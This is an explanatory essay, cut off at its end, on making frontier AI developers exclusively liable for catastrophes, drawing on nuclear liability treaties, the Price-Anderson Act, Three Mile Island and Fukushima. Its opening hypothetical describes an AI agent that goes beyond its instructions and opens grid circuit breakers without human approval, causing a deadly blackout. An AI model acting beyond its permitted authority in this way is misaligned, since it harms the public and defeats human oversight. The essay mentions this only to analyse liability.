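# Channeling Liability for AI Catastrophes Exclusively to the Model Developer

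## What does it mean to channel liability to one party?

Channeling liability means deciding in advance that one party will pay for the damage from an accident, whatever part others played in causing it. The standard example is nuclear law. Under the nuclear treaties, and in a looser form under the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a plant (the company licensed to run it) pays for an accident, and the firms that designed, built and supplied the plant do not. Some writers on AI law want a similar rule for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The frontier developer, the company that trains and controls such a model, would pay for the damage.

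### A blackout and the firms behind it

Suppose an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision, shuts down the power grid across several states for ten days. Hospitals run out of generator fuel, water pumps stop, and people die. The losses total $100 billion.

Six firms were involved. A chip maker sold the processors used to train the model. A data supplier sold the developer some of the training material, including old control-room logs from power companies. The developer trained the model and sells access to it. A cloud provider owns the data centers where the model runs. The utility that owns the grid hired a contractor to automate its maintenance. The contractor built the agent on top of the model and connected it to the grid's switches, which makes the contractor a deployer, the usual term for a business that puts someone else's model to use.

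Investigators find that several parties were careless. The developer's tests had shown that the model sometimes went beyond its instructions, but the developer released it with only a partial fix. The contractor let the agent open circuit breakers without a person's approval. The cloud provider's security staff saw a warning about the agent's traffic and closed the ticket. The chips worked as designed, and nobody can tell whether the purchased logs made any difference.

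This mix of parties is common. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes a network of data providers, compute providers, model developers, hosting services, model adapters and application developers behind a typical system. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), no one in such a network fully understands how the whole system works. Here, the developer did not know that its model controlled circuit breakers, and the contractor had never seen the test results.

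### What ordinary law would do

Without a special statute, the victims would sue under tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful injury, and their usual claim would be negligence. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists five things an American plaintiff must generally prove: a duty of care, a breach of it, factual causation, a legally sufficient connection between the breach and the injury, and damages. To prove factual causation, the victims must show that the blackout would not have happened but for what the defendant did. Nearly every defendant would meet that test, even the chip maker, since without chips there would have been no model. The other elements rule out some of these defendants. A chip maker that sold sound processors, for example, breached no duty. The developer would find it harder to avoid liability, but it could argue that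 the contractor's removal of human approval was unforeseeable. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) found little if any case law on how courts would treat that argument from the maker of a general-purpose model.

Negligence law also often does not compensate people for lost income unless they were injured or their property was damaged, and a blackout causes much of this kind of loss. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts should extend the duty of care to economic injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. The $100 billion in the example includes only losses for which the law allows compensation.

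Strict liability makes a defendant pay for harm it caused whether or not it was careless. *Your AI Breaks It?*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, gives the examples of a neighbor's dynamite and pet tiger. The owner pays for the injury even after taking every reasonable precaution, because the activity is "abnormally dangerous." Courts could in principle put frontier AI in the same class, though van der Merwe and colleagues observe that judges are generally reluctant to add activities to it. Ramakrishnan proposes a standard between negligence and strict liability, a malfunction doctrine borrowed from product law. It lets a court infer the defendant's failing from how the system malfunctioned, so the victim need not identify the exact flaw.

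The AI agent can't be held liable, because it is not a legal person and owns nothing, but jurors may still blame it. Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 American participants short stories about harm involving generative AI, such as a voice-cloning scam and a loss of data, and 36 percent of them assigned some fault to the AI system. When the researchers told participants that the system could bear no fault, the blame often moved to the victim or the user. Estimates of how often this happened range from 27 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the counting method. None of the stories involved a disaster, but the fault percentages that everything below depends on are still less reliable than they look.

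When several careless defendants contribute to a loss, courts need a rule for dividing it among them. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole loss, minus any share that is the victim's own fault, from any one of them. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a victim who loses $100,000 is 1 percent at fault, a rich defendant 1 percent and a poor defendant 98 percent. The rich defendant owes $1,000 under several liability, but the victim can collect $99,000 from it under joint and several liability.

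In the blackout case, the contractor can pay $1 billion, including insurance, the developer can pay $60 billion before it becomes insolvent, and the cloud provider can pay any amount. If a jury assigns 50 percent of the fault to the contractor, 40 percent to the developer and 10 percent to the cloud provider, several liability lets the victims collect $1 billion, $40 billion and $10 billion, leaving $49 billion unpaid. Under joint and several liability, they collect everything, but the cloud provider pays at least $39 billion despite being only 10 percent at fault. As a compromise, some states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant with at least 51 percent of the fault, which no firm here has. The shares would also be hard to prove. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) raises this difficulty for any chain in which separate companies supply data, train, fine-tune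 and deploy.

A defendant that has paid more than its share can usually claim the excess from the others, which is called contribution. Contribution is one form of recourse, the right of a party that has paid victims to recover some or all of the money from someone else. A contract can also create recourse through an indemnity, which is one party's promise to cover another's liability. For example, the developer's terms of sale might require the contractor to indemnify it for anything the agent does. Victims can still sue the developer because the promise does not bind them, and the developer can recover no more than the contractor's $1 billion.

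That limit is the judgment-proof problem. A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it would owe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) explains that such a party has too little reason to take care, because it has less to lose than the law assumes. The contractor loses the same $1 billion whether the blackout costs $2 billion or $100 billion. A firm as rich as the developer would be judgment-proof only in a very large disaster, which is the kind at issue here. The usual remedy is compulsory insurance. The insurer charges premiums that reflect the expected loss, so the firm pays for the risk every year, and pays less if the insurer can see that it has become safer. The law has to require the insurance because a firm gains nothing by insuring against damages it would never pay. Insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning that a firm takes less care once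 somebody else bears the loss. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk, but this part of the argument is standard economics.

### Three kinds of channeling

Legal channeling makes one party the only one legally liable to victims and bars their claims against everyone else. Abraham's *Nuclear Liability* notes that the bar holds even if another party was at fault. In the blackout, a court would dismiss claims against the contractor and the cloud provider without considering the open breakers or the closed ticket. The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on Supplemental Compensation for Nuclear Damage*, an analysis of a 1997 treaty, explains that the operator can recover money from others only where a written contract provides for it, or from an individual who caused the accident on purpose. Under the same rule, an AI developer could recover money from its cloud provider only if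 it had negotiated that right beforehand.

Under economic channeling, several parties remain legally liable, but one party's insurance or indemnity pays for all of them. The United States uses this approach for nuclear accidents. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Inquiry on Preparation of Report to Congress* (2021) describes the department's indemnity for its contractors' nuclear work as "omnibus coverage of all persons." If an AI model caused a blackout, victims could sue the cloud provider, and a jury could find the provider careless, but the developer's insurance or indemnity would pay the judgment.

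A third arrangement can be called one-way channeling because it adds liability for one party without removing it from the others. A statute imposes a new, typically strict, liability on the developer, and other firms can still be sued under existing law.

The table applies each rule to the blackout and to a smaller one that costs $10 billion. It uses the jury's shares and assumes joint and several liability, no cap, no public fund and no contractual recourse. The developer can pay at most $60 billion, including insurance.

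| Rule | Whom victims can sue | Who bears a $10 billion loss | Who bears a $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence law | Anyone they can prove careless | Contractor $1 billion; developer $4–8 billion; cloud provider $1–5 billion, depending on whom victims collect from | Contractor $1 billion; developer $40–60 billion; cloud provider $39–59 billion |
| Legal channeling | The developer only | Developer, all of it | Developer $60 billion; victims $40 billion |
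| Economic channeling | Anyone who is liable | Developer's insurance or indemnity, all of it | Developer $60 billion; cloud provider $39 billion; contractor $1 billion |
| One-way channeling | The developer without proof of carelessness; others with it | Developer $8 billion, after recovering $1 billion each from contractor and cloud provider | Developer $60 billion; cloud provider $39 billion; contractor $1 billion |

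In the smaller blackout, every rule compensates the victims in full, and the rules differ only in which firm bears the loss. In the larger one, legal channeling leaves $40 billion unpaid because it gives immunity to the one firm that could have covered the developer's shortfall. Economic channeling has the same gap if a cap protects everyone under the developer's cover. This is a good reason to ask where the money would come from if a proposal makes only one party liable and that party runs out.

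### Exclusivity, strictness, caps and insurance

Channeling is usually part of a package of four rules. Exclusivity bars claims against everyone but one party. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. A liability cap limits what the liable party must pay, and compulsory insurance requires that party to secure the money in advance. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear liability* lists all four among the main principles of the nuclear treaties, and *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) recommends them for frontier AI developers.

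Exclusive liability, strict liability, liability caps and compulsory insurance don't logically require one another, and real laws have separated them. Germany, Switzerland and Japan hold the nuclear operator exclusively liable without a cap. US nuclear law combines strict liability, a cap and compulsory insurance, but Faure and Vanden Borre (2008) stress in *Compensating Nuclear Damage* that it does not channel liability exclusively to the operator. A tiger's owner is strictly liable but may have no insurance, while motorists in nearly every American state must carry insurance even though they are generally liable only for careless driving.

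The case for channeling AI liability to the developer has to rest on exclusivity, not on the benefits of the other features. *Liability for Nuclear Damage*, by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, explains that strict liability spares victims from proving how the accident happened, while exclusive liability spares them from working out who was responsible. Strict liability alone would let the blackout's victims skip the argument over the developer's test results. Exclusivity would also spare them from looking for other defendants, but it would bar them from suing any.

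### The two claims in dispute

Supporters hold that making a single party liable simplifies both claims and insurance. Victims have one defendant, with no dispute over how to divide liability among several firms. If six firms could each be liable for the same blackout, each would need cover for it, and insurers would have to set aside money several times for one event. Trout (2024) argues that exclusive liability reduces litigation and insurers' total exposure, which keeps premiums down and lets insurers offer more cover.

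Critics argue that immunity gives the parties it protects less reason to take care. For Faure and Vanden Borre, the crucial question is whether everyone who creates a nuclear risk, including suppliers, faces the social costs of their actions. The criticism has some force for AI because reducing the risk usually takes more than one actor, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). The cloud provider that closed the ticket would know in advance that it would owe the victims nothing.

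Abraham traces legal channeling to a 1959 report by Harvard Law School and the Atomic Industrial Forum, which argued that operators would buy only from suppliers with the best reputation for safety, so the operator's liability would give suppliers a reason to be careful too. The case for channeling AI liability depends heavily on whether this also holds for AI developers. The developer in the blackout chose its chip maker, data supplier and cloud provider, and could have written safety terms into each contract. But the utility chose the contractor, whom the developer may have known only as one of millions of paying accounts.

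## How does channeling work in nuclear law?

Channeling dealt with a problem that held up the nuclear industry in the 1950s. Governments wanted private companies to build power plants, but a reactor maker that earned a modest profit on a sale could face accident claims larger than the whole company was worth. American manufacturers told Congress that they would not take that risk. Insurers had no accident record to price from and offered only a fraction of what a serious accident might cost. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy $60 million of private insurance, about as much as the market would sell, and added $500 million of government coverage. It also capped liability, which encouraged private investment in nuclear power, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator of nuclear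 plants.

Insurers also worried about paying several times for one accident. Ordinary insurance policies exclude nuclear accidents, so the insurers in each country formed a pool. Every member commits a fixed sum each year and pays the same proportion of any claim. Faure and Vanden Borre report that members will commit much more to nuclear risks than to ordinary industrial ones, because each knows exactly how much it can lose. They lose that certainty if several companies hold policies for the same reactor.

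Suppose a pool can bear a loss of $60 million, and the operator, the reactor's designer, the builder and a pump maker could all be liable for one accident. If the pool sells each of them $60 million of cover, the accident could cost it $240 million. To stay within its limit, it could sell each of them only $15 million. Victims who could prove a case only against the operator would have $15 million to share instead of $60 million. Channeling makes only the operator liable, so the pool can sell it the full $60 million of cover.

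The official commentary on the Paris Convention, the older of the two main nuclear treaties, gives two main reasons for channeling. One is its effect on insurance, and the other is to avoid "complicated and lengthy actions and counter-actions" over who is liable. The commentary appears with the treaty in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022), which also lists the exemption of builders and suppliers among the system's primary objectives, alongside compensation for victims. Governments therefore wanted supplier immunity for its own sake as well as for its effect on insurance. The commentary's safety argument is that operators are in the best position to ensure safety, but it offers no evidence for this.

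### The Paris and Vienna conventions

About sixteen governments, nearly all of them Western European, signed the Paris Convention in July 1960. It came into force on April 1, 1968, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (1968). The Vienna Convention of 1963, which the International Atomic Energy Agency sponsored, is open to countries worldwide. Faure and Vanden Borre find the same principles in both. Governments have amended the Paris Convention three times, and the latest changes took effect in January 2022.

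Article 3 of the Paris Convention makes the operator of a nuclear installation liable "upon proof that such damage was caused by a nuclear incident" at that installation. Liability is strict, so a victim has to prove only the damage and its cause. The victim does not have to work out who the operator is, because Article 1 defines the operator as the party that the public authorities have designated or recognized, normally the license holder, and a court must accept their choice.

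The operator has few defenses. Article 9 excuses it if the accident was the direct result of war, civil war or insurrection. The earlier text, in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy*, also excused it after an exceptional natural disaster, unless national law provided otherwise. Terrorism is not on the list, so the operator has to pay for damage caused by a terrorist attack on its plant.

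Because nuclear material moves between companies, the treaty also has rules for transferring liability. Under Article 4, an operator that ships fuel to another plant stays liable until the receiving operator takes charge of the fuel or accepts liability in a written contract. If someone steals the fuel, the operator that last had it or had accepted liability for it still pays. If two operators are liable for the same damage, Article 5 generally lets victims collect from either, up to each operator's limit. An AI statute would have to settle similar questions, such as who pays when somebody steals a model or when two developers' models contribute to one disaster.

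Article 6 contains the channeling rule. Victims may claim "only against an operator liable" for the damage, or against its insurer where national law allows, and "no other person shall be liable," not even the maker of a defective part.

Article 6 also bars claims against the operator outside the treaty. Even a victim who can prove that the operator was careless cannot sue for negligence to collect more than the treaty allows. Faure and Skogh (1992), in *Compensation for Damages Caused by Nuclear Accidents*, note that the Belgian Senate made this clear when debating the country's 1985 nuclear liability law. Victims give up their ordinary rights against everyone, including the operator, in exchange for a claim that is easier to prove.

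Article 6(f) allows the operator recourse only "if and to the extent that it is so provided expressly by contract," or against an individual who caused the damage intentionally. If a pump maker's engineer sabotages a reactor, the operator can sue the engineer, but it can sue the pump maker only if their contract provides for it, even though employers are often liable for what their staff do.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency defends this rule by arguing that if operators could recover freely from suppliers, suppliers would have to duplicate the operator's insurance "with no additional benefit to victims." That is right about the operator's recourse, since any money recovered would go to the operator. It is less convincing as a defense of the ban on victims' own claims against suppliers. That ban would leave $40 billion unpaid in the larger blackout.

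The earlier text of Article 7 limited the operator's liability to 15 million Special Drawing Rights, a unit based on several currencies. That was worth about $25 million in 2008. Countries could choose a higher or lower limit, but not less than 5 million. The official explanation at the time was that "unlimited liability could easily lead to the ruin of the operator" without adding much to victims' compensation. Around 1990, according to Faure and Skogh, an operator's liability was limited to about $10 million in France and $95 million in Britain. The current Article 7 instead requires member countries to make operators liable for at least €700 million per accident, or €70 million for low-risk installations. Countries may set a higher limit or none.

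Article 10 requires the operator to "have and maintain insurance or other financial security" for the required amount. An insurer must give two months' notice before canceling, and the money can be used only to compensate for nuclear damage. If the insurance is missing or insufficient, the government must make up the difference, up to at least the treaty minimum. Where liability is unlimited, the government still sets a limit on the security, so liability above that limit is backed only by the operator's own assets.

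Under Article 13, jurisdiction lies "only with the courts" of the country where the accident happened, apart from special cases such as accidents at sea. That country must choose a single court to handle all the claims, and other member countries must enforce its final judgments without rehearing the case. Victims abroad therefore have to sue in the country of the accident, but they compete for the same fund under the same rules as everyone else.

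The Vienna Convention has a corresponding rule on each of these points. Article IV makes the operator's liability "absolute," and Article X requires any contract that gives the operator recourse to be in writing.

| Rule | Paris Convention | Vienna Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Operator liable without proof of carelessness | Article 3 | Articles II and IV |
| Nobody else liable to victims | Article 6(a) and (b) | Article II(5) |
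| Recourse only by contract or against an intentional wrongdoer | Article 6(f) | Article X |
| Minimum amount of liability | Article 7: €700 million | Article V: $5 million in the 1963 text |
| Compulsory insurance or other security | Article 10 | Article VII |
| Courts of one country only | Article 13 | Article XI |

One member of the Paris Convention, Greece, kept the right to depart from Article 6. It may leave suppliers legally liable, provided that the operator's insurance or public funds cover that liability in full, including the cost of defending against unfounded claims. This arrangement would be economic channeling, as in the United States.

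### The American variant

Under the Price-Anderson Act, state law still determines whom victims can sue, but the operator's cover pays the claims. That cover extends to "anyone liable" for "public liability," which means "any legal liability arising out of or resulting from a nuclear incident." The definition excludes claims arising from war, workers' compensation claims and claims for damage to property at the plant site. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, a single law firm defended the operator, the designer and the builder, because the same cover would pay for the loss and they had no need to blame one another.

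A supplier in this position can still face a lawsuit, have to hand over internal documents and lose in court. Legal channeling would spare it these burdens.

Because state law continues to apply, American victims might have to prove negligence, which victims under the treaties never have to do. Congress partly closed this gap in 1966 with a special rule for an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence." The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes this as an incident that results in a severe release of radioactivity, and the NRC decides whether an accident qualifies. If it does, everyone under the cover loses several defenses:

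- that they were not at fault;
- that the victim's own conduct contributed to the harm;
- that they have immunity as a charity or a government body;
- that the victim sued too late, as long as the victim sued within three years of learning of the injury and its cause.

Faure and Vanden Borre conclude that the result is effectively strict liability. Victims still have to prove that the accident caused their injuries, which can be difficult with cancers that appear years later. If the NRC decides that an accident does not qualify, victims must meet whatever standard state law sets. Since 1988, the federal court in the district where the accident happened has been able to take over all the claims, so the American system also has something close to the treaties' single court.

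At first, most of the money came from taxpayers. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's $500 million with a charge on the nuclear industry, and by 1982 the industry was providing all of it. According to the NRC, the system now has two tiers. In the first, the operator of each site must buy $500 million of primary insurance, up from $450 million before 2024. American Nuclear Insurers, the country's only pool for this business, sells the insurance, and the premium for a site with one reactor averages about $1.1 million a year.

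If claims exceed $500 million, operators pay through the shared tier. Each owes the same amount for every reactor it has in the system, up to about $158 million per reactor. The system covers 95 reactors, including one at San Onofre in California that no longer runs, so this tier can provide about $15 billion. If a court finds that claims may exceed both tiers, operators can owe another 5 percent, or $7.9 million per reactor. This brings the total to a little over $16 billion, or about $16.1 billion according to the American Nuclear Society. The society notes that the charge per reactor rises with inflation every five years.

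The shared tier is a promise to pay after an accident, so operators put no money into it beforehand. They must show that they could pay, usually by signing a bond with American Nuclear Insurers. As of 2004, the insurers had agreed to advance up to $30 million if operators defaulted, and the NRC could pay a defaulting operator's share and recover the money later. Faure and Vanden Borre acknowledge that the bond could push a weak operator into insolvency. The scheme relies on most of the industry remaining solvent after a disaster that might lead the public to demand the closure of every plant.

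The liability cap applies to everyone the coverage protects. Once both tiers of coverage are used up, victims cannot collect the rest from the reactor's manufacturer, even if a court has found it negligent. Congress has committed to consider further relief but not to provide it. A 2024 law extended the Price-Anderson Act to December 31, 2065, and plants licensed before then will keep their coverage afterward.

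### A $7 billion accident

Faure and Vanden Borre calculate who would have paid for a $7 billion accident under the system as it stood in 2008. The plant's insurer would have paid the first $300 million. The operators of the system's 104 reactors would have owed the other $6.7 billion, or $64.4 million per reactor. Because they owed at most $15 million per reactor in a year, they would have needed five years to pay.

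With current figures, the insurer pays $500 million and the operators of 95 reactors share the remaining $6.5 billion. Each reactor's share is $68.4 million, or 43 percent of the maximum. The yearly limit, which has risen with inflation like the maximum, is now about $24.7 million per reactor. Operators would therefore pay that amount per reactor in each of the first two years and $19 million in the third. The whole industry would pay about $2.35 billion in each of the first two years and $1.8 billion in the third. According to Faure and Vanden Borre, victims would not have to wait for the installments, because the NRC would advance the money and collect it from operators with interest.

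The same accident would produce less compensation in a country that applies only the minimum treaty rules. The operator pays the first €700 million. A supplementary treaty, the Brussels Convention, adds €500 million of public money from the country where the plant stands and €300 million from all member countries together. The table converts these sums at the exchange rate Faure and Vanden Borre used in 2008. A weaker euro would make the unpaid part larger.

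| Source of money | United States, 2008 | United States, current figures | Paris and Brussels conventions, current minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's insurance | $300 million | $500 million | $1.1 billion |
| Charge on all reactors | $6.7 billion | $6.5 billion | None |
| Public funds | None | None | $1.3 billion |
| Unpaid | None | None | $4.6 billion |
| Cost per reactor | $64.4 million over five years | $68.4 million over three years | No charge |

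Under the treaties, victims left with $4.6 billion of unpaid losses have no one else to sue. They recover more if their government has set a higher limit, or if it has set no limit and the operator is rich. The American system pays the whole $7 billion because the industry shares the loss, and it would pay the same amount if suppliers were immune. It stops paying at about $16 billion, so a nuclear accident as costly as the $100 billion blackout would leave victims with some $84 billion of uncompensated losses.

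By the American figures, the company that had the accident also bears little of the loss. If it owned a single reactor, it would pay $68.4 million, or about 1 percent of the $7 billion. Its insurer would pay 7 percent, and the owners of the other 94 reactors would pay the remaining 92 percent. Economists have criticized this kind of spreading for its effect on incentives. But the company would also lose its reactor, which may well worry it more.

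### What a supplier still risks

The treaties exclude damage to the plant itself from the operator's liability to others, and the American cover excludes it too, so that repairs to a reactor cannot use up the money for the public. An operator that loses its reactor because of a faulty component may therefore have a large claim against the component's maker, with no nuclear liability fund to pay it. Under the Paris Convention, the operator would normally have to base that claim on the purchase contract, because Article 6 preserves only contractual rights over on-site property and claims against an individual who caused the damage on purpose. American law has no equivalent restriction, and the owner of Three Mile Island sued the company that had made its reactor.

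The operator's own losses can be much larger than the public's claims. Faure and Skogh cite estimates of about $1 billion for cleaning up Three Mile Island, and between $1 billion and $3 billion more for the loss of a nearly new reactor. The NRC has since required operators to carry $1.06 billion of insurance per site for stabilizing and decontaminating a damaged plant. This insurance pays the operator regardless of who was at fault, so the operator has less need to sue. But an insurer that has paid the operator may try to recover the money from the supplier, unless the purchase contract prevents it.

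Suppliers also remain exposed in countries outside the treaties. Faure and Vanden Borre cite a count from around 2000 in which countries outside the Paris and Vienna systems had more than half of the world's nuclear capacity. Several of them had adopted similar rules, but elsewhere a supplier could face ordinary tort law with no cap. In 2007, Congress found that American suppliers faced "potentially unlimited liability" for accidents abroad. The United States joined the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, which has been in force since 2015, partly to reduce this risk. American suppliers have to cover the country's contribution to the convention's international fund, which Faure and Vanden Borre estimated at between $65 million and $164 million per accident. Protection still varies among member countries, since India belongs to the convention and its law gives operators recourse against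 suppliers of defective equipment.

Radiation can also cross from a treaty country into one that has not joined. Victims there might sue the reactor's supplier in their own courts, which the treaty does not bind. Under Article 6(d) of the Paris Convention, a supplier that has had to compensate people under the law of a non-member country takes over their rights against the operator, up to the amount it has paid. But it acquires only the rights those victims had under the treaty. If the treaty did not cover them, or the operator's liability has reached its limit, the supplier bears the loss.

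The last risk is one a supplier accepts by agreement. An operator can insist on a right of recourse in the purchase contract, and a large utility with several reactor makers competing for its order is better placed to get one than a small utility with a single bidder. A supplier that agrees will want insurance against an accident, so for that contract two companies are again paying to insure the same risk.

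## What has channeling done when it was tested?

Nuclear liability rules have had few tests because serious accidents at power plants are rare. On March 28, 1979, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island. Little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area for several days. According to the NRC, private insurers had $140 million in coverage available. The insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left and reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. They also paid claims from a class action that residents brought over economic losses. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, they had spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs.

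The operator's cover pays even when a supplier is liable, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences explains, so a family that lost a week's wages because of Three Mile Island gained nothing by finding out whether the operator or the reactor's designer had been careless. Nobody had immunity, so the accident is decent evidence that shared cover can keep claims simple without a bar on suing suppliers. It is weak evidence about larger disasters, since it used up only half of the primary insurance. Shared cover also did not help with the hardest claims, those of about 2,000 residents who sued over cancers and other illnesses. Federal courts dismissed their cases because they could not prove that they had received a harmful dose of radiation.

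### Fukushima

The Fukushima accident cost more than a thousand times as much. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and disabled the pumps that cooled its reactors. The cores melted, hydrogen explosions followed, and the government evacuated everyone within 20 kilometers. Japan's 1961 compensation law made the operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the only party liable. In *Imamura v. General Electric Company* (2020), a suit over the accident, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit noted that victims had to prove only causation and damage, and that the law set no cap on liability.

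TEPCO had paid ¥11.74 trillion (about $78 billion at 150 yen to the dollar) by July 31, 2026, according to its progress report *福島復興本社における賠償・環境再生・復興推進等に関する取り組み状況* (2026). It expects to pay ¥13.76 trillion in total, up from its October 2011 estimate of ¥1 trillion. The table shows what TEPCO has agreed to pay so far and what it expects to pay in total, in trillions of yen. Most of the remaining money is for decontamination.

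| Type of loss | Agreed by July 2026 | Expected in total |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals' distress, lost wages and evacuation costs | 2.39 | 2.49 |
| Businesses' and farmers' lost income, including from shipping bans and damaged reputations | 3.53 | 3.69 |
| Lost property, replacement housing and a health fund | 2.05 | 2.27 |
| Decontamination | 3.77 | 5.30 |
| Total (rounded) | 11.74 | 13.76 |

Almost all of this money came from the state. The law had required TEPCO to arrange ¥120 billion of cover in advance, about 1 percent of the compensation it has since paid. After the accident, the government paid ¥188.9 billion under an indemnity agreement, and parliament created a public corporation, funded by government bonds, to give TEPCO grants. TEPCO requests more whenever its payments are about to exceed what it has received. TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation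 and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026) records the 172nd request, in August 2026, which brought the grants to ¥11.56 trillion. The grants and indemnity together slightly exceed all the compensation paid by the end of July.

NDF and TEPCO's *第五次総合特別事業計画* (2026), the business plan that the government approved in January, includes recovering public funds in its basic policy. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators pay yearly contributions for this purpose. The arrangement resembles the American shared tier, except that the state advances the money and the industry repays it over decades. Exclusive liability made clear whom victims should ask for compensation, but the payments depended on public credit.

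### How quickly victims were paid

TEPCO opened claims to individuals in August 2011 and to businesses in September, and it made its first full payments in October. Owners of homes and land could not claim for them until March 2013, and owners of farmland could not until that November. By August 2017, almost six and a half years after the accident, TEPCO had paid about ¥7.5 trillion, or 64 percent of the total to date. Some of the later payments added to earlier compensation for the same events. In 2023, for example, TEPCO began paying more for distress after a government committee revised its guidelines.

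Most victims claimed directly from TEPCO, which applied standard formulas based on the committee's guidelines. Those who disliked its offer could go to court or to a free public mediation service, the Nuclear Damages Dispute Resolution Center (原子力損害賠償紛争解決センター, 2026). The center received 521 cases in 2011 and closed six. A year later, 3,201 cases were waiting. In 2014 and 2015 it closed more than 4,000 cases a year with about 2,700 waiting at any time, which implies that an average case took six to eight months. About 79 percent of the cases it has closed ended in a settlement. Mediation failed in 140 cases because TEPCO refused the mediators' proposal. TEPCO's own employees or their families had brought 85 of those cases, and the company has not refused a proposal since 2020.

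Mediated settlements total about ¥367 billion, only 3 percent of what TEPCO has paid. Lawsuits have been fewer but have taken longer. TEPCO's *原子力損害賠償のお支払い状況等* (2026) lists 731 lawsuits by the end of May 2026, 55 of which were still open. Jiji Press' *Fukushima N-Plant Evacuees Settle with TEPCO* (2026) reports that 176 people who had fled Fukushima settled a suit in Sapporo in August 2026, more than 15 years after the accident.

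This is a fairly good record for a disaster of this size. Exclusive liability probably helped, because nobody had to decide how much of a farmer's loss belonged to TEPCO and how much to a reactor maker. But strict liability, standard formulas and public money also sped up payment, and the Fukushima case alone does not show how much each contributed. If TEPCO had been exclusively liable but had only its ¥120 billion of cover, most victims would have had to wait for bankruptcy proceedings.

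### Suits against the state and the reactor makers

About 3,700 residents sued the government in four cases, arguing that it should have made TEPCO prepare for a large tsunami. Japan's Supreme Court ruled against them in June 2022, holding that the tsunami would have caused the damage even if the industry minister had ordered a stronger seawall (Yamaguchi 2022, *Japan top court*). The ruling rested on causation, not channeling. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the decision left TEPCO solely responsible for about ¥1.4 billion of damages in those cases.

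Channeling decided the suits against the companies that made the Fukushima reactors. General Electric designed all six and built three, and Toshiba and Hitachi built the others. About 3,800 people from Japan and 32 other countries sued the three companies for largely symbolic sums. A Japanese court rejected the suit in July 2016, according to AFP's *Fukushima reactor makers not liable* (2016).

The Tokyo High Court upheld the decision. The claimants argued that immunity for reactor makers violated their constitutional rights to property, equality and access to the courts. The judges accepted that the law restricts victims' property rights by limiting whom they can claim against. They found the restriction reasonable because the operator's liability was strict and unlimited, the operator had to have financial cover, and the government had to help without an upper limit if the operator could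 not pay. They said these rules together protected victims better than ordinary tort law would. The court's justification for immunity therefore depended on the government's open-ended promise. A statute that gave AI suppliers immunity but left victims with only the developer's assets would not have that justification.

The claimants had also asked to enforce, on TEPCO's behalf, any claim it had against the reactor makers. Japanese law lets creditors do this when a debtor cannot pay them. The court refused because TEPCO was solvent, citing its continuing payments to victims and the state grants that ensured it could make them.

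In *Imamura*, four people and six organizations from Fukushima sued GE in Massachusetts, where it had its headquarters, on behalf of as many as 150,000 residents and hundreds of businesses. They alleged that GE had lowered a natural cliff at the site by more than sixty feet to save money, put emergency generators in seaside basements without flood protection, and provided no backup if the generators failed. The district court dismissed the suit because Japan was a more suitable place for it, and the appeals court agreed in April 2020. The plaintiffs could not recover from GE in Japan, but they could recover from TEPCO, and the judges thought this adequate "regardless of which entity ultimately foots the bill." They compared the situation to that of a victim who collects a whole judgment from one of two wrongdoers, which holds only if TEPCO can pay.

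*Cooper* was a harder case for GE, because the plaintiffs were American sailors whom the Navy had sent to help after the tsunami. They sued TEPCO and GE in California, saying that radiation from the plant had injured them. An appeals court let the case proceed in 2017. According to Justia's summary of *Cooper v. Tokyo Electric Power Co* (2020), the court later found that California would hold GE strictly liable for a design defect, whereas Japan would bar the claim. The judges concluded that Japan had more to lose if they did not apply its law, so they dismissed the claims against GE permanently. They also dismissed the claims against TEPCO, in deference to Japan's wish to hear them.

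The US Supreme Court declined to review the case in March 2021, ten years after the accident. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Rings Eight Bells and Ends Navy Sailor Fukushima Suit* (2021) advises suppliers to study the liability rules of every country where they do business. This is sensible because GE's immunity in these cases depended on American judges choosing to apply Japanese law or send the plaintiffs to Japan, which no treaty required. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation will govern suits over future accidents in its member countries, but AI has no equivalent treaty. A model developer's suppliers could have immunity at home and still spend years defending lawsuits abroad.

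### India's two laws

Neither accident shows what suppliers do when they lack this protection. India is the nearest thing to a natural experiment because it has tried both rules. Its parliament passed a nuclear liability act in 2010, when the Bhopal disaster was still a political issue. The 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal had killed thousands, and survivors had received little compensation after long delays. The 2010 Act made the operator liable to victims for up to ₹15 billion, or about $160 million. Unlike the treaties, it let an operator that had paid victims recover from a supplier whose defective equipment or substandard services had caused the accident, even if their contract gave the operator no such right, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* explains.

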